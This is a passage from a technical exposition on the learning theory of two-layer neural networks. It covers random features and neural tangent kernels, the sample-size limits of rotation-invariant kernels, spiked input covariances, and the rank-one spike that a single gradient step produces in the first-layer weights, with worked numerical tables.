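The formula is this short because the built-in penalty happens to be optimal when the activation and the target are both ReLU. If a trained network has a test error of 0.10 at n/d = 4, it does better than the untrained features, but a better estimate of the linear part could account for all of the improvement. If its error is 0.05, it must have learned some of the nonlinear part.

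The error formula also implies that an untrained network whose activation has μ₁ = 0 can memorise its training labels and still predict nothing about new inputs, because its equivalent features contain only noise. This is relevant to a suggestion by Pennington and Worah, who found that random features memorise training labels better when the activation has a weaker linear part, and proposed that activations with μ₁ = 0 might improve training.

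### The neural tangent kernel

Lazy training moves the first-layer weights as well, so one might expect it to get below the floor. It doesn't, because the weights move so little that a first-order expansion around their initial values describes the network. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, write out the expansion. Up to the scale of the output, the change in the network is

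Σ Δaᵢ · σ(wᵢ·x) + Σ aᵢ · (Δwᵢ·x) · σ′(wᵢ·x)

where aᵢ and wᵢ are initial weights and Δaᵢ and Δwᵢ are their changes. This is linear in the changes. Lazy training therefore fits a linear model on features that the initial weights determine: the hidden features σ(wᵢ·x) and the vectors xσ′(wᵢ·x). The inner products of these features form the neural tangent kernel, although many papers, including this one, use the term "neural tangent" for the second group alone.

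The kernel stays fixed at its initial value throughout lazy training, so the bound of Ba and colleagues applies to it. Adding layers does not help, because the neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights is rotation-invariant at any depth (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021, *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*). In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) treat kernel ridge regression, random features and neural tangent features together as linearisations of the same network.

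### Higher-degree targets need more data

The error floor falls if n grows faster than d. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) prove that kernel ridge regression with n well above d^ℓ but well below d^(ℓ+1) learns only the polynomial components of the target up to degree ℓ. No other method based on a rotation-invariant kernel does better. These methods therefore need about d^ℓ examples to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ.

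For the ReLU target, the Hermite expansion gives the successive floors.

| Number of examples | Highest degree learned | Floor | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| between d and d² | 1 | 0.091 | 27% |
| between d² and d⁴ | 2 | 0.011 | 3.3% |
| between d⁴ and d⁶ | 4 | 0.005 | 1.4% |

The odd degrees above 1 are missing because ReLU is a linear function plus an even one. For d = 1,000, reducing the error from 27% to 3.3% takes well over a million examples.

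The rule follows from the number of coefficients to be learned. A general quadratic function of 1,000 variables has about 500,000 second-degree coefficients, and a cubic has about 167 million of third degree. Even if the target depends on a single direction, a rotation-invariant kernel does not favor (β·x)² over any other quadratic function, so the data must determine all the coefficients. Training the weights can avoid this requirement. Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) cite a result that a network with one hidden neuron learns a single-neuron target from about d log d examples. The corresponding kernel's error stays positive for any number of examples polynomial in d.

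The number of neurons imposes a similar limit. Even with unlimited data, random features with N between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. Neural tangent features reach degree ℓ + 1, because each neuron contributes d parameters instead of one. In simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) in 20 to 100 dimensions, random features did no better than a constant prediction on a quadratic target, the sum of half of the squared coordinates minus the sum of the other half. Neural tangent features learned this target but failed on a sum of cubic terms. The researchers then used their knowledge of the cubic target to point the neurons along the coordinate axes. Fitting the output layer alone now gave a much lower error, so the architecture could represent the function and the random directions had caused the failure.

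*How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) finds this barrier for a range of input distributions, kernel scalings and rates of eigenvalue decay. If the inputs vary mostly along a few directions, however, a smaller effective dimension replaces d. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that random features are "by no means the whole story". It notes that large enough networks provably learn low-degree polynomials through random features, but that such polynomials can't express even one ReLU neuron with large weights.

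*An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) extends the analysis of kernel spectra to n of order d^ℓ, but Gaussian equivalence for the errors doesn't always carry over to this regime. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) find that for a single-index target, with n and N of order d², the equivalence gives wrong errors whenever either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic. At this scale the model learns part of the term (β·x)² − 1, which has a skewed distribution that a Gaussian variable cannot match. Their correction keeps this term as it is and replaces only the remaining features with Gaussian ones. In the proportional limit, the equivalence holds for untrained features but can fail after large gradient steps.

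### What the random-features error curve can and cannot show

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the exact test error of ridge regression on random features in the proportional limit. In one example, the activation is ReLU, the target is linear, the labels have no noise and n = 3d. With almost no ridge penalty, the error falls as N grows, then rises to a sharp peak at N = n and falls again. This is the double descent curve that researchers had also seen in neural networks. The error is lowest when N is much larger than n.

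The peak appears because the feature matrix is square at N = n and has singular values close to zero, so fitting the labels exactly requires very large output weights. These weights make the term μ₂²|a|²/N in the test error very large. This happens even with noiseless labels, because the nonlinear part of the features acts as noise. A larger ridge penalty keeps the weights small, and with the best penalty the peak disappears.

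The calculation thus explains how neural networks can fit their training data exactly and still predict well, and why making them larger often helps, even though its random weights are never trained on the labels. Double descent, or an error that falls with width, is therefore not evidence of feature learning. The curve depends on n/d, N/d, the penalty, the label noise, the activation and the strengths of the target's linear and nonlinear parts. It doesn't depend on β, because the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

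### Outliers in untrained kernels

An untrained conjugate kernel can have outlier eigenvalues on pure-noise inputs. The most obvious one comes from an activation whose mean, μ₀, isn't zero. If F is the n × N matrix of features, a nonzero μ₀ adds an eigenvalue of about Nμ₀² to FᵀF/n, which is 159 for ReLU with N = 1,000. Subtracting the mean from the activation removes this outlier.

The quadratic part of the activation can produce others, as Benigni and Péché (2022) show in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*. To see why, average H₂(w·x) = (w·x)² − 1 over standard Gaussian inputs, which gives |w|² − 1. A neuron whose weight vector is slightly too long thus has a slightly raised output on all inputs, and these shifts together form a rank-one matrix. If the entries of w are independent with variance 1/d, the variance of |w|² is (k − 1)/d, where k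 is the kurtosis of the entries: the average fourth power divided by the squared variance. This gives the rank-one matrix a strength of

α = c₂² · (k − 1) · N/d

Inputs of unequal length have the same effect on all neurons at once, where k is now the kurtosis of the input entries. The weights and the inputs can therefore each produce one outlier.

Let γ = N/n and let α be the larger of the two strengths. If the activation has no linear part and variance 1, the outlier follows the spiked covariance model with α in place of θ. It appears when α > √γ, at (1 + α)(1 + γ/α). Benigni and Péché give an example with the activation (t² − 1)/√2, N = d, n = 10d and inputs with entries ±1. If the weights are also ±1, all lengths are equal, k is 1 and no outlier appears. If the weights are Gaussian, k is 3 and α is 1, and the formula predicts an outlier at 2.2, above the edge of the bulk at 1.73.

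For activations that also have a linear part, Benigni and Péché relate the largest eigenvalue to that of a linear model with a low-rank addition. That eigenvalue's expected position follows from the general equation A(z)·B(z) = 1/s², with the bulk of the untrained kernel as the noise. Their proofs require very smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

An odd activation such as tanh avoids both problems, because μ₀ and c₂ are then zero. Benigni and Péché prove that the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge of the bulk whenever the activation is centred and c₂ = 0. Ba and colleagues assume an odd activation in their analysis of the trained kernel so that any outlier after the gradient step comes from training. But without bias terms, a network with an odd activation can represent only odd functions, so it cannot fit |β·x|. With other activations, one can centre the features and give all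 weight vectors and inputs the same length, or compute the spectrum at initialisation and discount the outliers already there.

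## Placing the spike in the input data

On d-dimensional isotropic inputs, a fixed kernel needs about d² examples to learn a quadratic target. For small colour images, with about 3,000 pixel values each, that would be roughly nine million examples. Yet kernels fitted to some tens of thousands of images come close to neural networks on several image classification tasks. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani and colleagues propose that kernels do well here because most of an image's variance lies in its low spatial frequencies, and the labels depend mainly on those frequencies.

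### The spiked covariates model

Their model divides the d input dimensions into a signal subspace of dimension d₀ and a noise subspace of dimension d − d₀. An input is

x = Uz₀ + U⊥z₁

where the columns of U and U⊥ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. The vector z₀ is uniform on a sphere of radius r√d₀, and z₁ is uniform on a sphere of radius √(d − d₀). Each signal coordinate then has variance r² and each noise coordinate has variance 1, so r² is the ratio of signal to noise variance. The target depends on the signal coordinates alone. For most purposes these inputs behave like Gaussian vectors with covariance I + (r² − 1)UUᵀ, which is the spiked covariance model with d₀ equal spikes of excess variance θ = r² − 1.

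For kernel ridge regression, all that matters about r² and d₀ is the effective dimension

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

Ghorbani and colleagues prove that if n is well above d_eff^ℓ and well below d_eff^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression learns only the target's polynomial components up to degree ℓ. This is the isotropic rule with d_eff in place of d. The result holds for kernels that are smooth functions of x·x′/d and for any ridge penalty up to constant size.

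The formula makes sense if one remembers that such a kernel compares inputs through x·x′, to which each direction contributes in proportion to its variance. Dividing the total variance by the variance of one signal direction gives

(d₀r² + d − d₀) / r² = d₀ + (d − d₀)/r²

This is how many directions there would be if all of them were as strong as the signal. It is always between d_eff and 2d_eff, and this factor of at most 2 does not affect the theorem, which involves only powers of d.

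Take d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. The counts below are powers of d_eff and leave out constants and logarithms.

| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Examples for a quadratic target | Examples for a cubic target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,000,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

A stronger signal stops helping the kernel at r² = d/d₀ = 64, where the kernel does as well as it would on the 16 signal coordinates alone.

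A spike that PCA can detect may still be far too weak to help a kernel much. PCA can find a single spike with θ = 1 once n exceeds d. In the spiked covariates model, θ = 1 means r² = 2, which only halves the effective dimension, so the number of samples a kernel needs to learn a quadratic target still grows as d². The exponent changes only if r² grows as a power of d.

The effective dimension also replaces d in the number of neurons that random features and neural tangent features need. A network with trainable first-layer weights can align all its neurons with the signal subspace, so the width it needs depends on d₀, regardless of r². Such weights exist, but this doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds them. It does suggest that the gap between networks and kernels should be widest for isotropic inputs and close at r² = d/d₀.

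### Experiments on synthetic data and images

Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with the same dimensions, d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, and with r² from 1 to 512. Their target had equal parts of degree 2, 3 and 4. They compared a two-layer network of 4,096 neurons with ridge regression on the neural tangent kernel, using 50 to 100,000 examples. The kernel's error was much larger than the network's and rose quickly as r² fell. The kernel's error curves for different r² nearly coincided when plotted against log n / log d_eff, and each reached the error of the best degree-ℓ polynomial when this ratio was about ℓ, as the theorem predicts. The network's error also rose as r² fell, though more slowly. The theory doesn't explain this rise, because it bounds only what a network can represent.

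They tested this on real images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added Gaussian noise to the high frequencies of every training and test image, but not to the low-frequency region that holds over 95% of the variation. The noise makes the inputs more isotropic, so it should hurt kernels more than networks. Without noise, the two-layer network, random features, neural tangent features, the corresponding infinite-width kernels and even a quadratic polynomial all had similar accuracy. As the noise grew, random features, neural tangent features and the kernels lost accuracy rapidly, while the network lost less and ended up well ahead. They repeated the experiment with greyscale airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The network led the neural tangent kernel by 0.6 percentage points on clean images and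 by 4.5 points when the noise had three times the norm of the image.

They also tried the opposite intervention, replacing the lowest frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. The high-variance directions of the data keep their variance but no longer carry information about the label. They used fully connected networks with two and three layers for Fashion-MNIST, and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the corresponding neural tangent kernel initially matched the network's accuracy but lost accuracy much faster as they replaced more frequencies.

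Each intervention breaks a different part of the model and has the predicted effect, which is fairly good evidence for the qualitative idea. They don't test the formula, because real images have no clean division into d₀ signal directions and noise, so there is no d_eff to calculate. We also can't tell from accuracy whether the networks' weights had turned towards the informative frequencies. Ghorbani and colleagues call the model highly stylised and expect that a nonlinear description, such as sparsity in a wavelet basis, would suit images better.

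Later work has measured the anisotropy more directly. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (2021) varies it by projecting images onto their top T frequencies, and compares an ordinary kernel with a convolutional one at each T. A much sharper test comes from Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They approximate a kernel's eigenfunctions by products of Hermite polynomials in the principal components of the data. If γᵢ is the variance along component i, the eigenvalue of such a product is

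λ = c_ℓ · γ₁^(a₁) · γ₂^(a₂) · …

where aᵢ is the degree in component i, ℓ is the total degree, and c_ℓ is a constant that depends on the kernel. A polynomial with a large eigenvalue needs few examples, so a kernel learns functions of the strong directions first. With only the covariance matrix and a polynomial decomposition of the labels, they predicted kernel test errors on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet, three image datasets, without ever computing a kernel matrix.

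Karkada and colleagues also trained three-layer ReLU networks on one Hermite polynomial at a time, in a regime where the features change. The training time needed to reach a low error was roughly proportional to 1/√λ. So the data covariance also sets the order in which these networks learn, even though they aren't kernels. The approximation gets worse on simpler datasets such as MNIST and on tabular data, whose coordinates look less Gaussian, and fails for narrow kernels.

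Their "effective dimension" differs from d_eff. It is (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where Σ is the input covariance and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and r² = 8, it equals 635, whereas d_eff is 128.

### One spike along the target direction

A single spike lets us compare kernels and trained networks on equal terms. In *Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2023) take Gaussian inputs with covariance I + θμμᵀ. The target is a polynomial of the input's projection onto μ, with the projection rescaled to variance 1. The polynomial has degree p and information exponent k. The number of examples is proportional to the input dimension d, and the spike strength grows as θ = d^b, with b between 0 and 1 (the paper writes β for this exponent). They ask how large b must be for each method to learn the target.

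- Kernel ridge regression learns the target if and only if b ≥ 1 − 1/p.
- For a two-layer network trained with gradient descent, b > 1 − 1/k is enough.

The kernel condition is consistent with the sample count implied by the effective dimension, d_eff = d/θ = d^(1−b). A kernel method needs about d^(p(1−b)) examples to learn a degree-p polynomial, and n is of order d, so p(1 − b) can be at most 1. The network condition has the same form with k in place of p, and since k is never larger than p, it is never essentially stricter than the kernel condition.

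For example, the target z⁴, where z is the rescaled projection, has the Hermite expansion H₄ + 6H₂ + 3, so p = 4 and k = 2. The kernel needs b ≥ 3/4, while the network needs b > 1/2. With d = 10,000, and ignoring constants, these thresholds correspond to spike strengths of 1,000 and 100.

A spike of strength 250 is an intermediate case. The effective dimension is 40, so a kernel needs about 1,600 examples to learn the quadratic part of the target and about 2.6 million to learn the quartic part. With 10,000 examples, the kernel should learn the quadratic part, which makes up 75% of the target's variance, but not the quartic part, which makes up the other 25%. A trained network can learn both, because once its weights have aligned with μ through the quadratic part, the quartic part is another function of one variable.

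For H₃ alone, p and k are both 3 and the two thresholds are equal, at 2/3. The advantage of training therefore depends on the target having a low-degree part that aligns the weights with the right direction. The network result is only a sufficient condition, so weaker spikes might be enough.

Running PCA and then fitting a polynomial in the top principal component also does well here, without any feature learning by gradient descent. At n = d = 10,000 and θ = 250, that component has an overlap of 0.996 with μ. The direction is therefore easy to find, and the kernel does poorly because it receives the raw inputs, with all their noise directions.

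### How gradient descent can miss an aligned spike

In *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023) show that a spike along the target direction can make a common form of gradient descent fail, even though one would expect it to make training easier. They study a single ReLU neuron and keep its weight vector w at length 1 throughout training. Theorists often use this "spherical" dynamics because only the direction of w matters. The inputs have covariance Σ = (I + θββᵀ)/(1 + θ), where the spike direction β is also the target direction.

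Let m be the cosine between w and β. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is

½ · E[σ(w·x)²] − E[σ(w·x) · y]

With isotropic inputs the first term is the same for every direction, so reducing the loss means increasing the correlation with the label. With a spike, the first term for ReLU is

(1 + θm²) / (4(1 + θ))

which grows with m. When w turns towards the spike, the neuron's output gets larger, and the squared loss penalises a large output that does not yet match the label. The correlation term pulls the other way, but near a random start it is only of order θ^((k−1)/2) · m^k. At m = 1/√d, the push away from β wins unless θ is at least of order d^((k−2)/(k−1)).

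For example, let d = 10,000, θ = 50 and k = 4, and let the target be H₄ scaled to variance 1, with the sign that favours alignment. At m = 0.01, the slope of the first term is about 40 times that of the second. Training therefore drives w away from the target direction.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove the general statement for targets with mean zero and k > 2. If θ lies between a constant and order d^((k−2)/(k−1)), then with probability at least 0.99 the cosine never rises above order 1/√d, however long training lasts. The proof uses the exact expected loss, so more data would not help. This theorem is consistent with the positive result for trained networks, since at k = 4 the failure result applies up to about d^(2/3) and the positive result starts above d^(3/4).

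Dividing w·x by its standard deviation, √(wᵀΣw), before applying the activation fixes this. Batch normalisation, a standard component of deep networks, does something similar with the mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. After the division, the size of the neuron's output no longer depends on the direction of w, so the first term is constant again and only the correlation with the label varies with that direction. The spike now helps from the start, because the relevant cosine is between Σ^(1/2)w and Σ^(1/2)β, and in the example it starts at 0.07 instead of 0.01. If this cosine starts positive and the Hermite coefficients of the activation and target have compatible signs, the normalised dynamics reaches the target direction.

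The failure comes from a simplification, fixing the neuron's length and output weight, so it doesn't imply that ordinary networks get stuck in this way. But it shows that proofs for isotropic data can break down when the data have a spike, even a favourable one.

### When the spike and the target disagree

In practice, the strongest direction in the data is rarely exactly the one that determines the labels. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues let the cosine between spike and target shrink as d^(−a), where a = 0 is perfect alignment and a = 1/2 corresponds to a random direction. When the spike strength is θ = d^b, the normalised dynamics has three regimes. If b < a, the spike does not help. If b is between a and 2a, both its strength and its direction matter, and if b > 2a, only its strength matters.

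The table gives the number of examples needed for k = 4, up to logarithmic factors. On isotropic data, the same full-batch method needs about d⁴ examples. Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the estimated covariance, so that the strong direction doesn't dominate the updates.

| Alignment a | Strength b | Normalised | Normalised and preconditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | d^3.2 | d^1.6 |
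| 0.3 | 0.5 | d^3.8 | d^2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | d^4.8 | d^4 |

In the last row, the guarantee without preconditioning is worse than on isotropic data, because an uninformative spike makes the problem badly conditioned. In the middle row, starting the weights at the spike direction, which one can estimate from unlabelled inputs, would improve the guarantee with preconditioning from d^2.8 to d^1.3.

All these counts are upper bounds, and some are loose. For perfect alignment with k = 2 and b = 0.6, the preconditioned bound is d^1.4, but Ba and colleagues prove that order d is enough. The theorem for ReLU also assumes about n² extra unlabelled inputs for estimating the covariance.

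For kernels, the eigenvalue formula of Karkada and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many more examples are needed when the target is misaligned with the spikes. Each coordinate in a polynomial multiplies the number of examples by the total variance divided by the variance of that coordinate. In the spiked covariates model with d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and r² = 8, the total variance is 1,136. A product of two signal coordinates then needs about 20,000 examples, a signal coordinate times a noise coordinate about 160,000, and a product of two noise coordinates about 1.3 million. Stronger spikes reduce the number of examples needed for functions of the signal but increase it for functions of the noise coordinates alone. At r² = 64, a product of two noise coordinates needs about 4 million examples, four times as many as with isotropic data.

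A misaligned spike can also make training look more successful than it is. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) treats the cosine A between spike and target as a parameter alongside the spike strength, for networks without nonlinear activations. The simplest such case is linear regression. Starting from zero weights and following the gradient of the expected loss, with time t in suitable units, the error is

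A²(1 + θ) · e^(−2(1+θ)t) + (1 − A²) · e^(−2t)

With θ = 9 and A = 0.3, the first term starts at 0.90 and the second at 0.91. The spike direction has an overlap of 0.09 with the target but accounts for about half of the initial error, and its share decays ten times faster than the rest. A steep early fall in the loss may therefore come from a direction that overlaps little with the target.

Alignment also matters when the weights stay random. According to *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features under Spiked Covariance* (2024), the spike's size and its alignment with the labels determine whether a random features model behaves like a linear or a nonlinear model. For isotropic inputs, Gaussian equivalence means that untrained features can learn only the linear part of the target, but this result implies that the limit does not always hold for spiked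 inputs.

Finally, the covariance may contain no information about the relevant direction. Suppose that one coordinate takes the values ±1 with equal probability and all others are standard Gaussian. Every coordinate has variance 1, so PCA cannot single out the non-Gaussian one, although its average fourth power is 1 and that of the others is 3. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) studies a similar "spiked cumulant" model, in which a network has to distinguish such inputs from Gaussian noise. After whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, both classes have the identity as their covariance. Linear networks therefore cannot separate the classes, and a method has to use higher moments to do so.

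### Power-law covariances

A few strong directions above flat noise are a poor description of many real datasets. The covariance eigenvalues of natural images fall off gradually, roughly as j^(−α) for the j-th largest, with no gap between signal and noise. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, work out the error of kernel ridge regression on Gaussian data with such a spectrum. The effective dimension is again the total variance divided by the largest variance:

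1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + … + d^(−α)

If α is below 1, this grows as d^(1−α). For d = 1,000 and α = 0.5, it is about 62. If α is above 1, it stays bounded as d grows. At α = 1.31, which is close to the value for CIFAR-10 images, it never exceeds about 3.8, although each image has 3,072 coordinates.

How much a kernel gains again depends on the target's direction. For α below 1, a kernel needs on the order of d^(m(1−α)) examples to learn the degree-m part of a single-index target along the strongest direction. Along the weakest direction, it needs on the order of d^m, as on isotropic data. With α = 0.5, learning a quadratic target therefore takes on the order of d examples along the strongest direction and d² along the weakest.

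The error from label noise, however, still peaks near n = d, d² and so on, regardless of the target's direction, though the peaks shrink as α approaches 1. On isotropic data, the kernel learns each new degree at the sample size where the noise error peaks. With an aligned target, these happen at different sample sizes, so the learning curve can improve at one and peak at another.

For α above 1, the steps in the learning curve can disappear. Rizzi and colleagues find that for a random target direction and no ridge penalty, the part of the error that doesn't come from label noise falls roughly as n^(−(α−1)). At α = 1.31, ten times as much data about halves this part. The part that comes from label noise stops falling with n unless there is a ridge penalty. But for a target along the weakest direction, a finite part of the error remains at any sample size of order d^κ if the target has components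 of degree κ or higher. The single-index results depend on a numerically supported conjecture that Hermite polynomials can be used in place of the kernel's true eigenfunctions.

The hidden layer passes the power law on. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, consider Gaussian inputs with α above 1, random Gaussian weights and a polynomial activation of degree q. They prove that the j-th eigenvalue of the covariance of the hidden features is of order

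(log^(q−1)(j + 1) / j)^α

for almost all j up to the number of neurons. The exponent is the same as in the inputs, apart from a logarithmic correction. Their simulations show similar decay for ReLU, and for CIFAR-10 images in place of Gaussian data.

An untrained layer can have a heavy-tailed feature spectrum simply because the data have one, so a heavy tail alone does not show that a network has learned features. Paquette and colleagues also fitted the exponent for CIFAR-10 images and their features in several networks. It was 1.35 for the images and, after training, 1.53 in the last layer of a fully connected network and 1.40 in the last layer of a ResNet-20, a convolutional network with skip connections. But the logarithmic correction alone can shift the fitted exponent by up to 0.25 in a single random layer, so changes of this size are weak evidence that training has reshaped the features.

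## Deriving the spike from one gradient step

If the inputs are isotropic, neither the data nor the random initial weights have a preferred direction, so an outlier aligned with the target can only come from training. Ba and colleagues analyse a single gradient step on the first layer and derive the strength and direction of the spike it produces.

### The network and the step

The network is the same two-layer network as before, with a factor of 1/√N multiplying the weighted sum of the hidden features. The entries of W start as independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, so each weight vector has length about 1. The output weights aᵢ are also independent Gaussians, with variance 1/N. The N terms aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) therefore have random signs and a typical size of 1/√N, so their sum is of order 1 and the output is of order 1/√N. With a tanh activation and 2,000 neurons, the initial output has a typical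 size of about 0.014, which is negligible compared with labels of order 1.

Without the scaling factor 1/√N, the network trains lazily. Ba and colleagues trained both versions at d = 512, with n = N = 5,120, on a target made of two ReLU neurons. Both reached a training loss below 0.001, but the neurons moved away from their starting points and turned towards the target's two directions only in the version with the factor.

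The loss is half the average squared error. Its gradient with respect to wᵢ contains another factor of 1/√N, which Ba and colleagues cancel by multiplying the step size by √N. With the output weights frozen, one step changes neuron i by

Δwᵢ = η aᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) · σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) · xⱼ

where the sum runs over the training examples. If one leaves the ½ out of the loss, every gradient doubles and all the values of η below halve.

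### Why the step is nearly rank one

Since f(xⱼ) is tiny, we can drop it. The rest of the update depends on the neuron through aᵢ and the slope σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ), and aᵢ only sets the length and sign of the change. If the slope were constant, all neurons' weights would move along the same line, and the change in W would have exactly rank one.

The slope isn't constant, but for most common activations its average isn't zero either. The average is μ₁, the coefficient of the activation's linear part. Splitting the slope into this average and a remainder gives

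Δwᵢ = η aᵢ (g + rᵢ), with g = μ₁ · Xᵀy/n

The vector g is the same for every neuron, while rᵢ collects the fluctuations of neuron i's slope.

For a single neuron, rᵢ need not be small. With a tanh activation, a centred ReLU target and n/d = 4, g has length 0.35 and rᵢ about 0.09. But the rᵢ of different neurons point in nearly unrelated directions, so the matrix formed by stacking them has many small singular values, while the copies of g add up along a single direction. At d = 1,000 and N = 2,000, the largest singular value of the shared part is 0.35 (before multiplying by η), and that of the remainder is on the order of 0.01.

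Ba and colleagues describe this as two matrices with Frobenius norms (the root of the sum of squared entries) of the same order but very different operator norms (the largest singular value). They prove that replacing the whole gradient by the rank-one matrix agᵀ causes an error, in operator norm, of at most a constant times log²n/√n of the gradient's own norm. Hence

W₁ ≈ W₀ + η · agᵀ

The approximation also makes the spike independent of the initial weights, which enter the gradient only through the slopes and the network's output. Neither remains in the approximate gradient, so the vectors a and g depend only on the output weights and the data. The standard formulas for a spike added to a random matrix require this independence, so they apply here.

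### Xᵀy as an estimate of the target direction

The vector Xᵀy/n is the average of yⱼxⱼ over the training examples. Let the target have a linear part b·(β·x), where β has length 1. The nonlinear part is uncorrelated with x, so the expected value of yⱼxⱼ is bβ, and the average estimates the linear part.

To see how noisy the estimate is, write its squared length as a double sum over pairs of examples, divided by n². The roughly n² pairs of different examples contribute b² on average. The n pairs of an example with itself contribute yⱼ²|xⱼ|², which is about Qd, where Q is the average squared label. Therefore

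squared length of Xᵀy/n ≈ b² + Q·d/n

overlap of Xᵀy with β ≈ b² / (b² + Q·d/n)

The centred ReLU target has b = 0.5 and Q = 0.34. With n/d = 4, the squared length is 0.25 + 0.085 = 0.335 and the overlap is 0.75. A different step size cannot raise the overlap above 0.75, because the step uses only the direction of Xᵀy.

Everything in the labels adds to Q, but only the linear part adds to b, so the nonlinear part of the target acts as noise at this stage, just as it does for a fixed kernel. A constant offset in the labels has the same effect. With an uncentred ReLU target, Q is 0.5 and the cap falls to 0.67, so it helps to subtract the mean from the labels first. Label noise also adds its variance to Q. The printed theorem of Ba and colleagues omits this term, but their proof includes it.

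### The theorem

The spike's strength is the length of ηagᵀ. Since a has length about 1, this is

s = η μ₁ √(b² + Q·d/n)

Ba and colleagues prove that if s > (N/d)^(1/4), the largest singular value of W₁ and the overlap of its input-side singular vector with β converge to

singular value = √((1 + s²)(N/d + s²)) / s

overlap = [b² / (b² + Q·d/n)] · [1 − (N/d + s²) / (s²(1 + s²))]

Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk, 1 + √(N/d), and the overlap is 0. The bulk doesn't change.

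The singular value and the second bracket are the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, rescaled because the initial weights here have variance 1/d instead of 1/N. The first bracket is the overlap between Xᵀy and β, and the second is the overlap between the singular vector and Xᵀy. They multiply because the error from the training data is unrelated to the error from the initial weights. The classical theorems give only the second bracket, so Ba and colleagues had to track β separately in the resolvent calculation.

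### A worked case

For a tanh network, μ₁ is roughly 0.6, and for a centred ReLU target, b and Q are roughly 0.5 and 0.34. With these values, n/d = 4, N/d = 2 and no label noise, the strength is s = 0.347η and the threshold is 2^(1/4) = 1.19, so an outlier appears once η exceeds about 3.4.

| Step size η | Largest singular value | Overlap with β |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.41 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
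| 4 | 2.44 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 3.90 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 7.16 | 0.73 |

Increasing the step size from η = 5 to η = 10 raises the overlap a lot, but doubling it again adds little because the overlap is already close to its cap of 0.75. Beyond that point, raising the overlap much further requires more data.

The amount of data affects the outlier and the overlap in opposite ways. The next table keeps everything else fixed.

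| n/d | Threshold for η | Singular value at η = 10 | Overlap at η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 4.93 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.90 | 0.68 |
| unlimited | 4.0 | 3.50 | 0.88 |

With less data, Xᵀy contains more noise and is therefore longer, which makes the spike stronger and the outlier larger. But the extra length comes from noise in random directions, so a larger outlier can come with a worse estimate of β.

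Ba and colleagues' remark that the overlap is highest with unlimited data holds for large steps but not near the threshold. At η = 5, the formula gives an overlap of 0.44 for n/d = 4 and 0.42 for unlimited data, because the noise helps lift the spike out of the bulk. At η = 3.5, the spike exceeds the threshold for n/d = 4 but not for unlimited data.

Even labels that are pure noise can produce an outlier. If they have variance 0.34 and no relation to the inputs, then b = 0 and the threshold is η = 6.8. A step with η = 10 produces an outlier at 2.59, almost the same as the 2.58 that real labels produce at η = 5, but its overlap with any fixed direction is 0. An outlier after one step therefore shows that the network has fitted something in its training labels, but not that what it fitted generalises.

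The step moves individual neurons very little. At η = 5 and N = 2,000, a typical neuron's weight vector shifts by about 4% of its length, and the squared Frobenius norm of the shared change is 0.15% of the initial weights' squared norm. The outlier is visible because all the weight vectors shift along the same line.

### What one step cannot find

The calculation needs both μ₁ and b to be nonzero. If the activation's average slope is zero, the shared part of the gradient vanishes. If the target has no linear part, as with |β·x|, there may still be an outlier, but it contains only noise.

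Even a target with several relevant directions yields only one spike. Suppose the target is the sum of two functions, one of β₁·x and one of β₂·x, with equal linear coefficients and perpendicular directions. Xᵀy then estimates β₁ + β₂. With unlimited data and a large step, the overlap with each direction is 0.5, and the weights contain no information about how to separate the two.

In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) name these as the basic limits of one-step models. They cite a result that a single step needs on the order of d^k examples to learn a single-index target with information exponent k. At d = 1,000 and k = 2, that means about a million examples, no fewer than a rotation-invariant kernel needs.

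### Constant step size

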